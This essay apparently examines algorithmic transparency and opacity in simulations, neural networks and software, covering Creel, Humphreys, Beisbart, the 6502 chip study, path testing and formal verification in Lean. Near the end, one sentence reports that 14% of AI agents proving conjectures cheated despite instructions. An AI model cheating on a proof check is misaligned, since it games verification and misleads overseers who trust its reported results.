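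Blass and colleagues use the same example to show how code can conceal an algorithm. A programmer could write both versions for a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and represent each number as a row of strokes. The natural way to divide on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can turn into the same program. A reader of that program couldn't tell which version the programmer had in mind. But the reader may not be missing anything about the program itself, since it carries out both versions and only the programmer's intention remains unknown.

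Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm also depends on what people want the algorithm for. Someone who has to run Euclid's method on large numbers will care about the difference between two steps and 335. A mathematician who wants to extend it from numbers to polynomials will care about the underlying idea of repeatedly replacing something with a smaller remainder. Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of sameness will suit some purposes and not others.

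Even for one person with one purpose, small differences between programs can add up to a different algorithm. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one element as a *pivot*, putting smaller elements before it and larger ones after it, and then doing the same to each part. Some versions choose the pivot by taking the middle value of three elements. Using five elements instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five. But if a programmer keeps increasing the sample until it includes the whole list, choosing the first pivot becomes a big job, and few people would still call the method quicksort. So each program in a long chain can carry out the same algorithm as the next, although the first and last programs carry out different ones.

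In *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, Dean (2016) tests the most promising attempts at an exact rule for when two programs carry out the same algorithm. In 1971 the computer scientist Robin Milner suggested, roughly, that they do so if they perform the same important operations in the same order on the same data. Dean applies this to merge sort and the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. One program always does the leftmost merge available, so it begins by putting 8 and 7 in order. Another works from the right, beginning with 2 and 1 and reaching 8 and 7 only at its fifth merge. The two programs' merges can't be paired so that both the order and the numbers match. The programs therefore fail Milner's test, although computer scientists would readily call both of them merge sort.

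A looser test, requiring only that two runs start and finish in matching states, would count repeated addition and the formula as the same algorithm. For a test of intermediate strictness, people have to decide which operations are important, and Dean argues that they can do this only if they already know which algorithm they are looking for. This matters for functional transparency because a person trying to discover an unknown algorithm can't use a test that requires already knowing it.

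Newer proposals have not settled the matter. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. On this view, someone with the trace for every possible input would in a sense have the algorithm. But the summing program has infinitely many inputs and so infinitely many traces, and Creel wants people to know the short rule, "add each number in turn."

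Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. The distance is based on rules for rewriting programs without changing what they compute, such as "add a comment". It is the smallest number n such that a chain of rules, each of length at most n, turns one program into the other. Doubrovinski proves that every computable function has programs that are arbitrarily far apart. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no computer can estimate the distance even roughly.

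This distance is impossible to compute, and it also does little to distinguish familiar algorithms. Short rules can write a second program into the first one's comments, one character at a time, followed by a proof that the two compute the same function. One more rule can then check the proof and, if it is valid, switch to the second program. So whenever such a proof exists, the distance between the two programs is at most about the length of a proof checker. Repeated addition and the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 are within that limit, as is nearly every pair of programs that anyone would want to compare.

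According to Dean, computer scientists manage without an agreed definition of "algorithm" because they usually want an algorithm to solve some problem. Once they have proved that it gives the right answers and worked out how its running time grows with the size of the input, they rarely need to ask whether two programs carry out the same one.

The concept of functional transparency can be kept in much the same way, if people say what they want to know. To explain why the summing program printed 58, a person needs rules detailed enough to include the product 10,100. To judge whether a program can sort a billion stars by morning, the astronomer needs to know that it uses merge sort but not whether it merges from the left. The drawback is that Creel's boundary between algorithm and code then depends on the question. Repeated subtraction is part of the algorithm for the person who has to wait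 for the answer, but merely one way of coding division for the mathematician.

### Two other meanings of "functional transparency"

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, uses "functional transparency" to mean openness about the inner workings of an AI system, as opposed to "outward" transparency about matters such as why a company built the system, what it can really do, and whether customers know that they are talking to a machine. Walmsley then divides functional transparency into two kinds, using the example of COMPAS, a program that courts in several American states have consulted about the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. COMPAS calculates a score from the answers to 137 questions. *Type* functional transparency means knowing how the program weighs the answers in general, while *token* functional transparency means knowing how it arrived at a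 particular prisoner's score, such as 80%.

The type version is close to what Creel means. The token version concerns a single case, and people can sometimes have it without the type version, for instance if they know that a prisoner scored very high on a few key measures. However, COMPAS is an imperfect example for Creel's purposes because its owner treats the calculations as a trade secret.

A more distant meaning comes from machine learning. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, train a neural network so that, around each example, it behaves almost like some simple function. In one of their applications the network predicts the properties of molecules, and the simple functions are small decision trees that ask whether a molecule contains certain chemical structures. For each example they take a set of *m* nearby examples, $z_1$ to $z_m$, and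 measure how far the network *f* is, on average, from the simple function *g* that fits it best there:

$$\min_{g}\;\frac{d\big(f(z_1), g(z_1)\big) + \dots + d\big(f(z_m), g(z_m)\big)}{m}$$

Here *d* measures the difference between two outputs, and "min" is the smallest average difference that any of the simple functions achieves. Training penalises the network for this difference as well as for wrong predictions. The set of neighbours must not be too small. For example, a straight line can pass through any two points, so agreement with a line at two points would prove nothing.

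Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret a network trained in this way. People can usefully rely on it to behave approximately like a simple tree near a given molecule, but from this they learn only about its input-output function in one small region. Two networks could match the same tree through entirely different calculations, so the method doesn't provide functional transparency in Creel's sense.

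### The model and its users

Greif thinks much of the debate focuses too heavily on algorithms. People who complain of opacity may mean that they can't follow a model's calculations or that they can't see how the model relates to what it represents. Greif argues that the second problem remains even when every calculation is simple. One digital computer can imitate any other machine with the same few basic operations, and different sets of operations can do the same job. The operations therefore don't determine what the model is about. People establish that when they interpret its output, and which parts of the model matter depends on what they know and want to find out.

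The summing program's output of 5,050 could be the number of seats in a theatre whose rows grow by one seat at a time, or the number of handshakes when 101 people all shake hands with one another. A person might know the algorithm, the code and every detail of the run, and so have all three of Creel's kinds of transparency, without knowing which of these the program was counting.

Greif summarises classifications by other philosophers that include this distinction. Florian Boge (2021) separates *h-opacity*, not knowing how a model operates, from *w-opacity*, not knowing what it represents. Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine (2022) distinguish three kinds of opacity: *access opacity*, which concerns the structure of the system; *informational opacity*, which concerns the format in which it stores and handles information; and *link opacity*, which is a lack of information about what matters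 for explaining or predicting the phenomenon itself. Creel's three categories all concern how the model operates, so Fair's election equation would count as perfectly transparent under them, even though it doesn't help people understand voters.

This is a gap in the threefold division if people want it to cover everything that makes a model hard to understand. It matters less for detecting artifacts, Creel's other reason for wanting transparency. A climate scientist may know precisely which stretch of coast each grid box represents, and what each number represents about the sea there, and still think the physics produced the ice-free summer. To find the mistake, the scientist has to know that the program is adding heat.

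## Whether checking every step gives understanding

The hope that process transparency would also bring understanding rests on an argument with three premises:

1. In principle, people can check every step of a computation.
2. Anyone who has checked every step knows the whole process.
3. Anyone who knows the whole process knows which algorithm it carries out and why the output arose.

If all three are true, process transparency also provides functional transparency, and only the length of a climate run keeps people from knowing the algorithm and the reasons for the result. Creel attributes a view like this to Humphreys and objects that he "does not get two transparencies for the price of one." Nobody can check seven trillion box updates in practice, but the rest of the argument can be tested on a computation that takes only a few seconds to check.

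### A network on one line

Consider a very small neural network with two inputs, *x* and *y*:

$$\text{output} = \text{ReLU}(x - y) + y$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a fixed function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Given the inputs 7 and 3, the network subtracts 3 from 7 to get 4, ReLU leaves the 4 unchanged, and adding 3 gives 7. Given 2 and 5, the subtraction gives −3, ReLU turns it into 0, and adding 5 gives 5.

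Anyone who can subtract can check these six steps, but they might not notice that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. Showing that it always does so takes a short argument. When *x* is larger, ReLU leaves *x* − *y* unchanged, so adding *y* gives *x*. When *y* is larger, ReLU replaces the difference with zero, so adding *y* gives *y*. This argument isn't one of the six steps, and checking them more carefully wouldn't produce it.

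A person who has seen the argument knows without calculating that the network will return 250 when given 100 and 250. She can also see how to make it return the smaller number, by replacing ReLU with a function that turns positive numbers into zero and leaves negative numbers unchanged. Then 7 and 3 give 3, and 2 and 5 give 2.

As with the two ways of summing the numbers from 1 to 100, the output alone doesn't reveal the algorithm. For inputs that are never negative, another small network does the same job:

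$$\text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(x+y) + \text{ReLU}(x-y) + \text{ReLU}(y-x)\big]$$

For 7 and 3, this is half of 10 + 4 + 0, which is 7. It works because adding the gap between two numbers to their sum gives twice the larger one.

### One run and the whole program

A defender of the argument could rightly say that somebody who has checked two runs doesn't yet know the whole process. But "every step" could then mean either every step in a trace, which is the record of one run on one input, or every instruction in the program.

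Different networks can produce the same trace. Given 7 and 3, a network with no ReLU would go through the same numbers, because 7 − 3 + 3 is also 7. The run on 2 and 5 rules that network out, but not one whose fixed function is a ReLU capped at 6. The capped network matches the original at every step on both pairs, but returns 7 instead of 10 given 10 and 1. No finite set of traces would rule out every such alternative.

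Unlike the traces, the program's formula determines the output for every pair of numbers. The argument is therefore stronger if checking every step means checking every instruction. But Creel thinks that people can divide almost any program into steps and that doing so tells them little. Someone can always trace the path that a program takes, and much modern code is already divided into functions that each do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. If that division were enough to reveal the algorithm, nearly all software would be functionally transparent to anyone who could read it. Creel argues that even people with time to check everything by hand might not understand how the steps interact or how much each one contributed to the result.

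People divided up calculations like this long before electronic computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes an example used by Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century. During the French Revolution, human computers produced huge mathematical tables, and each of them needed to understand only their own step.

Checking every step may give little understanding, as the making of a table of squares shows. A worker starts from 1, adds 3 to get 4, adds 5 to get 9, adds 7 to get 16, and carries on, each time adding 2 more than the time before. Another worker could check every addition, and neither would need to know that the totals were squares. The mathematician in charge would understand the whole process, but only because he had designed it.

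### What Susan doesn't know

Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist", Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a large simulation and has checked every one. He argues that she may still not grasp how the computations are connected. For example, she may know that a variable *v* rises above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier *v* was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1, without knowing that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong in some particular way.

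The claim about connections is hard to accept for a single step. To check the new value of *v*, Susan has to know how the program calculates it. If the program adds up the three earlier values, she has to add them herself, so she will almost certainly see why the total is above 1. The claim is much more plausible over many steps. The final value of *v* may depend on a million earlier calculations, and a person who has checked every one may have no idea which of the early values affected it much.

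Susan could presumably work out what would have happened otherwise by redoing the whole calculation with the mistake put in. But she could have done that without checking the original run, so her answer would come from her extraordinary ability to calculate, not from the checking.

Beisbart thinks that Susan lacks understanding, and he takes his account of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Hills lists six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is the case. The person must be able to follow somebody else's explanation, give it in her own words, infer the outcome from the explanation, and supply the explanation when told the outcome. She must also be able to say how the outcome would change if the explanation were slightly different, and what would explain a slightly different outcome.

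The one-line network is easy to understand by this standard. If the second input had been 9 instead of 3, the output would have been 9 instead of 7. To get an output of 6 while keeping the 3, someone would have to change the 7 to a 6. An output of 2 is impossible while keeping the 3, because the output can't be smaller than either input.

Beisbart gives the example of HadCM3, a climate model that predicted that the average global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand this result, scientists would have to be able to infer how the figure would change if they represented clouds differently, or what they would have to change to get 0.32 metres, and nobody could make these inferences by hand.

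Beisbart thinks that merely *knowing* why the model gave 0.44 metres is much easier. Scientists know the model's starting state and equations, and they often have good evidence that the program solves those equations accurately enough. Together these facts explain the result. But this is a low standard for knowing why. The scientists could have given the same explanation if the program had printed 0.32, and they know that these facts lead to 0.44 only because they have seen the output.

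Some philosophers would also question how different knowledge and understanding are. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that understanding why uses the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical know-how. If so, Susan's trouble with inferences may mean that she doesn't fully know why the outcome arose. The argument would still fail, because checking the steps was supposed to provide this knowledge too.

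Beisbart builds his own definition of opacity from these ideas. A particular use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose, and a method is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are. He has in mind scientists who have built a simulation, know its variables, equations and code, and have just run it for the first time. Laboratory experiments and machine learning can also be opaque in this sense.

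Beisbart's definition is close to the ordinary meaning of "opaque", as he intended, but it has the disadvantage of covering two complaints. Someone told that a simulation is opaque in his sense wouldn't know whether to doubt its results or only to expect no explanation of them.

### Simple rules and long histories

Beisbart also mentions the Game of Life, Conway's grid of squares that switch on and off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All other squares are off at the next step. These rules are simple, yet Beisbart considers simulations of this kind opaque, because it's very hard to understand how their outcomes arise.

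For example, the R-pentomino, a starting pattern of five squares, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into shapes that stay still, repeat or travel across the grid. Someone could check every step on squared paper and still be unable to explain why it took 1,103 steps rather than 50.

With the one-line network, a person could check the steps without knowing the algorithm. In the Game of Life, people know the algorithm from the beginning, since it is just those few rules, and they still don't understand the outcome. Functional transparency is therefore not enough for understanding either. This is equally a problem for anyone who expects explanations from Creel's kind of transparency or from Humphreys's.

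Some patterns in the Game of Life do allow a shortcut. A *glider* is a group of five squares that returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Anyone who recognises a glider can predict that it will move 1,000 squares in 4,000 steps if nothing gets in its way. Gliders don't appear in the rules, and a person who looked only at single squares might never notice one.

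No shortcut works for every pattern. People have built working computers inside the Game of Life, so Alan Turing's results about computers imply that no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. In general, then, the Game of Life is computationally irreducible.

Creel makes a related objection to Humphreys, that the steps of a program may interact in a way that has no simpler summary. The idea comes from David Marr (1977), whose essay in *Artificial Intelligence* contrasts problems that have a clean general theory with problems that many processes solve by acting at once, where their "interaction is its own simplest description". His candidate for the second kind was predicting how a protein folds. At any moment only a few of the forces on the molecule matter, but those few are decisive, and most of the forces become important at some stage, so a simplified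 theory that ignored some of them would fail.

Marr also warned that failing to find a simple theory doesn't prove there isn't one, because a large, clumsy program may obscure it. This warning applies to Creel's objection too. Marr's own example, protein folding, is less clear than it looked in 1977, when the most promising studies simulated the forces in detail. The neural network AlphaFold now predicts the final shape of many proteins without simulating the folding, but its millions of weights are not a simple theory.

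### Weinberg's mountain of tape

Humphreys may not have held the view that Creel attributes to him. He claimed in 2004 that slowing down an irreducible computation would make it transparent, which supports the attribution, and Creel also points to his use of the phrase "explicit algorithm". But in the same discussion Humphreys borrowed Marr's description of processes whose interaction is its own simplest description. Slowing down such a process can't teach anyone a simpler description, because there isn't one. Either Humphreys used "transparent" to mean something less than knowledge of high-level rules, or the passage is inconsistent.

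The 2009 paper is harder to reconcile with the view. In it, Humphreys discusses agent-based simulations, in which many individuals, such as drivers in traffic, each follow their own rules. Large-scale patterns often appear only when the simulation runs, and people need new concepts to describe them. He illustrates the difficulty with a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Weinberg wrote that a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", in which it would be hard to recognise turbulence or temperature.

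Weinberg's imaginary physicist has the complete record but still lacks what matters. Humphreys quotes the remark with approval, so he seems to accept that knowing every detail need not bring understanding. He does attribute many of the special features of simulations to people's inability to know and understand the details. But even if understanding a process requires knowing its details, it doesn't follow that knowing them is enough. Creel's objections count against the three-premise argument regardless of who held it, though Humphreys probably no longer held it by 2009.

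Weinberg's examples also suggest that the physicist doesn't know what to calculate from the tape. Temperature depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion, so a person who knew this could use the tape to find the temperature. The tape contains all the data needed, but no instruction to take that average.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Two neuroscientists produced something rather like Weinberg's tape. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether popular ways of analysing brain data can reveal how a system works. Nobody knows the right answer for a brain, so they tried the methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console.

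Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, tiny electronic switches. A simulator based on this map recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, though Jonas and Kording simulated only the games starting up.

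They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two stored numbers to a circuit that adds them. Then it fetches the next instruction. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

None of the methods led to this description. One was to disable transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. That leaves at most 385 that affected one or two of the games. Some of these were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might think she had found a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors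 perform simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game.

Other methods found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors that switched on at rates closely following the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five they display had no direct role in setting that brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the activity of another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is using, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but these matches did little to explain how the chip processes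 information.

Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would be "in no way sufficient" for a real understanding of the brain. For computers, at least, their evidence shows only that someone can learn little from a complete record with poor methods, not that better methods would fail. They applied statistical methods to the 6502 chip rather than trying to read its circuit diagram as an engineer would. People do understand the 6502, and the map of its connections contained enough information for a working simulator. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that starting up three games used only a narrow range of its abilities.

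Understanding the chip wouldn't be enough to understand the games, either. The rules of Donkey Kong are in a program stored in memory, and the processor fetches and decodes instructions in the same way for all three games. Anyone who asks which algorithm the machine is carrying out therefore has to specify whether they mean the chip's or the game's.

The study has influenced arguments about brains more than arguments about computers. *Neuroscience needs behavior* calls the result "sobering" and uses it to question whether studying the brain's machinery is the best way to discover the processes behind behaviour. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that researchers could describe a chip one module at a time until the description would satisfy an engineer, but adds that nobody knows whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules as a processor does.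 If it doesn't, the brain may be more like Marr's protein, and researchers may look for a simple description that doesn't exist.

### Missing information or missing reasoning

The chip and the one-line network both suggest a defence of the original argument. A person who has the formula for the network has all the information needed to show that it returns the larger number, even if she hasn't drawn that conclusion. Similarly, the rules of chess settle whether White can always force a win, though nobody knows the answer. On this defence, a perfect reasoner who knew the whole program could work out the algorithm, and real people fail only because reasoning takes time and skill.

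This seems right as a claim about information. Reasoning can't recover a value that the program overwrote without logging it, but better methods can make it easier to draw new conclusions. Researchers have already worked out the learned algorithms of some small networks from their weights.

But the reasoning can take an enormous amount of computation. If each of the small particle-physics network's 19 inputs could take 1,000 different values, there would be 10⁵⁷ possible combinations, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need more than 10³⁷ years. The result would still be a table of inputs and outputs, not an algorithm.

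Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, concerns properties of a program's input-output function, such as always returning the larger of two numbers. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure, however slow, can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, apply this theorem to the question of what would count as success, which the microprocessor study left open. By their definition, a person has reverse engineered a system if she can supply a short program that takes a desired change in the system's behaviour and finds the smallest set of interventions that produces it. Requiring a short program rules out storing a simulation of the whole system, and requiring minimal interventions rules out replacing the system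 with another one. They have in mind interventions such as swapping the ReLU in the one-line network for its mirror image, which makes the network return the smaller number.

The definition makes Hills's demand for inferences about similar cases testable. Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under certain assumptions, no procedure can satisfy the definition for every system, even with full access to the "source code", meaning all the connections and what each part computes. The proof doesn't show that any particular system is beyond understanding, and they work through several simple systems that people can reverse engineer.

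People can also avoid much of the reasoning by changing something in a model and running it again. Beisbart considers this as an objection to his account, since climate scientists do this routinely and a new run seems to show directly what would have happened otherwise. He replies that the runs take too much computing time for scientists to draw such inferences easily. At four hours of processor time per simulated month, simulating the years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. He adds that practice with a model usually teaches scientists which way a result will move, but not how far. One team varied the settings of its simulated ocean, found only small changes in warming, and wrote that the next stage would be to understand why.

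The reply about computing time is the weaker one, because computing time depends on the machine. A trained network often gives an answer in a fraction of a second, and it would be odd if a faster computer were enough to make a climate model understandable. Beisbart also leaves open whether the knower should be a person alone or a person together with a computer. If the computer is included, fast reruns might count as part of the knower's own abilities.

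The ocean team's experience suggests a better reply, which also applies to fast models. Someone who tried the one-line network on twenty pairs of numbers would probably guess that it returns the larger number in each pair. She could then predict its output for many other pairs, but she wouldn't know that it works by subtracting *y* and adding it back. And if the first number never exceeded the second by more than 6 in the pairs she tried, she couldn't tell whether she had the original network or the capped one, which gives the wrong answer for 10 and 1.

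## Ways to verify a model: steps, algorithm and track record

Most people would trust the one-line network more after seeing it give twenty correct answers, even though these don't prove that it always returns the larger number. People can gain confidence in a result by checking the steps that produced it, by knowing the algorithm, or by looking at the track record of the program and others like it. In practice they combine all three, but an opaque model often rules out at least one, so it matters how much confidence each can provide by itself.

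### How many paths a program has

A *path* is one route through a program's instructions from start to finish. Whenever a program tests a condition and goes one of two ways, the number of possible paths can double. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that real programs contain about one such branch for every ten lines of code. A program of 1,000 lines would then have

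$$2^{1000/10} = 2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$$

paths. At one per second, testing them all would take about three trillion times the age of the universe, and 1,000 lines is very short for a scientific program. Automation doesn't help enough. If each test took only as long as light needs to travel one metre, the job would still take nearly ten thousand times the age of the universe. A program that does the testing also needs testing itself.

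Symons and Horner put the practical limit for testing every path at about 300 lines of code, which they say contain roughly 100 million paths. But a program of that length with 30 branches has about a billion paths, which would take 34 years to test at one per second. By their own standard, the limit is nearer 270 lines. This error does not affect their conclusion that nobody can test every path of a normal scientific program.

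The number of paths overstates how much testing a program needs, because many paths can never occur. Suppose a program's 100 branches test whether the same object weighs less than 1 kilogram, less than 2, and so on up to 100. Combining the outcomes gives 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but only 101 of them can occur.

Testers also don't need a separate path for every fault. If the inputs can set the outcome of each branch independently, two runs are enough to execute every line, one taking "yes" at every branch and the other taking "no". Some faults appear only when certain branch outcomes occur together, for instance when one branch stores a distance in feet and a later one reads it as metres. Ten well-chosen runs can cover every combination of outcomes for any two of the 100 branches. A fault that needed one particular combination of thirty branches would probably go undetected, and only exhaustive testing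 could rule out every fault of that kind.

### What a random sample can establish

Symons and Horner argue that testing a sample of a program's possible runs doesn't work the way polling a sample of voters does. Statistical inference applies to random variables, and they think a program's branches prevent anyone from assuming that its errors behave like one. They conclude that nobody can, in general, characterise the errors in a program of more than a few hundred lines.

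This goes too far. Suppose testers draw 3,000 inputs at random from the kind that users will supply, and the program handles all of them correctly. If it fails on a fraction *p* of such inputs, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

A program with a failure rate above 0.1% would therefore produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. In statistical terms, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of paths through the program. However many branches it has, the program either fails on a given input or doesn't, and drawing the input at random is enough to make the outcome a random variable.

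Symons and Horner also argue that the sample would have to grow exponentially with the number of paths, making it impossibly large. But they are calculating the sample needed to learn how errors are distributed over all the paths. Someone who only wants to know how often the program will be wrong needs to estimate a single number, its overall error rate.

In a later paper, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) grant that there is much to be said for "soak testing", which means running a program for a long time and recording its failures. They object that the resulting statistics describe observed behaviour and not the software itself. That is true, and 3,000 successful tests wouldn't help anyone find a faulty line of code. But the statistics are relevant to someone deciding whether to believe the program's next answer, because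 that is a question about its behaviour.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so testers who sample from today's levels of carbon dioxide get no guarantee about double those levels. Establishing a very low failure rate also takes a lot of testing. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion tests without a failure. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so a pacemaker that failed on 0.1% of beats would fail a hundred times a day. Symons and Horner note that engineers give typical pacemaker software very few paths, because an untested path might trigger a dangerous heart rhythm.

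The biggest difficulty in testing simulations is that someone has to know the right answer to each test. For example, nobody can yet check a climate model's 3,000 predictions for the year 2100.

### Proofs about programs

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without any tests. Take the program that sums the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by repeated addition. Suppose that after it has added *k*, its total is *k*(*k* + 1)/2. It then adds *k* + 1, which gives

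$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2} + (k+1) = \frac{(k+1)(k+2)}{2}.$$

This is the same formula with *k* + 1 in place of *k*. The formula holds at the start, when the total is zero, and if it holds after one addition, it holds after the next. The program is therefore correct for every *n*, provided the machine can store the total. If the program stores the total in a single byte, the proof fails at the 23rd addition, and anyone who tried to complete it would discover the fault.

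Rice's theorem implies that no method can take every program and either produce such a proof or find a fault. Symons and Horner reach the same conclusion from a simple specification (a statement of what a program must do), which is that the program must eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. If some checker could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. The program would then run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

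Engineers might dismiss this case as peculiar, so Symons and Horner offer a second proof, for specifications that require a program to do arithmetic. It uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem from logic, which implies that the axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many *models*, which here means systems of objects that obey the axioms. The ordinary numbers are one model. Others also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. On Symons and Horner's definition, verifying a program requires matching every model of the specification with a model of the program. Each match takes some time, so the verification would never finish.

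A reviewer objected that people who ask for arithmetic don't want the strange models. Symons and Horner reply that nothing in principle excludes them from a specification, and that a variant of the proof needs only standard models. The variant takes a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, and adds either the sentence or its negation as a new axiom. But any such sentence is true or false of the ordinary numbers, so only one of the two enlarged systems can be about them. The argument also assumes that every model needs its own check, whereas the proof about the summing program covered infinitely many cases at once. Turing's argument supports the conclusion much better.

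That conclusion concerns a single method for all programs, and people can still prove things about particular ones. Symons and Horner describe the successes of *model checking*, in which a computer searches the states that a system can reach for any that violate the specification. Engineers have used it to verify hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states, far more than the 10³⁰ paths that were beyond testing. This is possible because a model checker can treat huge sets of states together. Model checking also revealed errors in the design of a control system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes, some of which would have made the buildings less resistant.

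### Proofs that nobody can read

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, doubted that formal proofs would ever make people more confident in software. They argued that a mathematical proof convinces people only after other mathematicians have read it, explained it to one another, used it and generalised it, and that nobody would do this for the verification of a program, which is long, tedious and shallow. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and comes back to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He would know that the program was formally correct, but not the limits within which it would work or what would happen outside them.

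They also noted that a program begins with somebody's informal idea of what it should do, and no formal proof can show that the specification captures that idea. For example, if the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

In the same year the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar concern about mathematics. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked in more than a thousand hours. No mathematician could survey the whole proof. Tymoczko argued that people who accepted the theorem were relying partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, as in an experiment, and that this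 changed what mathematicians mean by a proof.

But a surveyable proof can also be wrong. De Millo and colleagues recount that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the same theorem in 1879. People could read it in full, yet it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. They also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each badly wanted to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. A third group then obtained the American result by another proof. People can check a surveyable proof for errors, but they may not do so, or may miss the errors.

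### What a machine check settles

Mathematicians can now use a computer to check every step of a proof. They write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People then have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on instead of the proof. This is an improvement because the kernel is short enough for specialists to read, and the same kernel can check every proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that a program of this kind had checked down to the axioms.

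De Millo and colleagues considered fully automatic verification out of the question. In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, occasionally predict that a fluid's speed becomes infinite. OpenAI used Lean to certify the proof, which Scientific American writes "all but guarantees" that it is correct.

The Lean check showed that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim about the equations, the informal step that De Millo and colleagues had pointed out. Small details can cause mistakes here. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, for instance, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0, and a carelessly worded statement about subtraction may be true only because of that definition. However, the statement and its definitions are usually much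 shorter than the proof, so people can survey them.

Checks like this are especially useful when an AI model writes the proof. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind had 100 AI agents work on 71 conjectures written in Lean and found that 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

The check did not show why the equations break down. A person who knows only that Lean accepted every step can be sure that the equations sometimes predict infinite speeds, but can't say what in them causes this or whether the ideas in the proof would solve other problems. De Millo and colleagues quote a similar remark by Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians. Bourbaki wrote that someone who has only verified a proof step by step has not understood it unless they also have a clear insight into the ideas behind that particular chain of deductions.

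People can gain that insight from a machine's proof, but they have to study it, because knowing only that the proof is correct doesn't provide the insight. In May 2026 an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder quotes a mathematician who learned from the disproof that constructions from number theory can reveal much more about such questions "than we suspected", and who expected number theorists to look at other problems in geometry.

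A formal check also can't validate a model against the real world. The Navier–Stokes proof correctly shows that, in rare cases, the equations predict infinite speed. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so in those cases the equations don't describe fluids.

### When the program departs from the algorithm

Knowing the algorithm does not guarantee that the program follows it. Creel describes two standard software packages in cosmology, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, used both to calculate the same correlation function, which measures how strongly things cluster at different distances. The results should have matched but didn't. While tracking down the differences, the scientists found coding errors, and they had to adjust details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the two packages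 agreed. Cosmologists had been using the packages without knowing about the integration errors.

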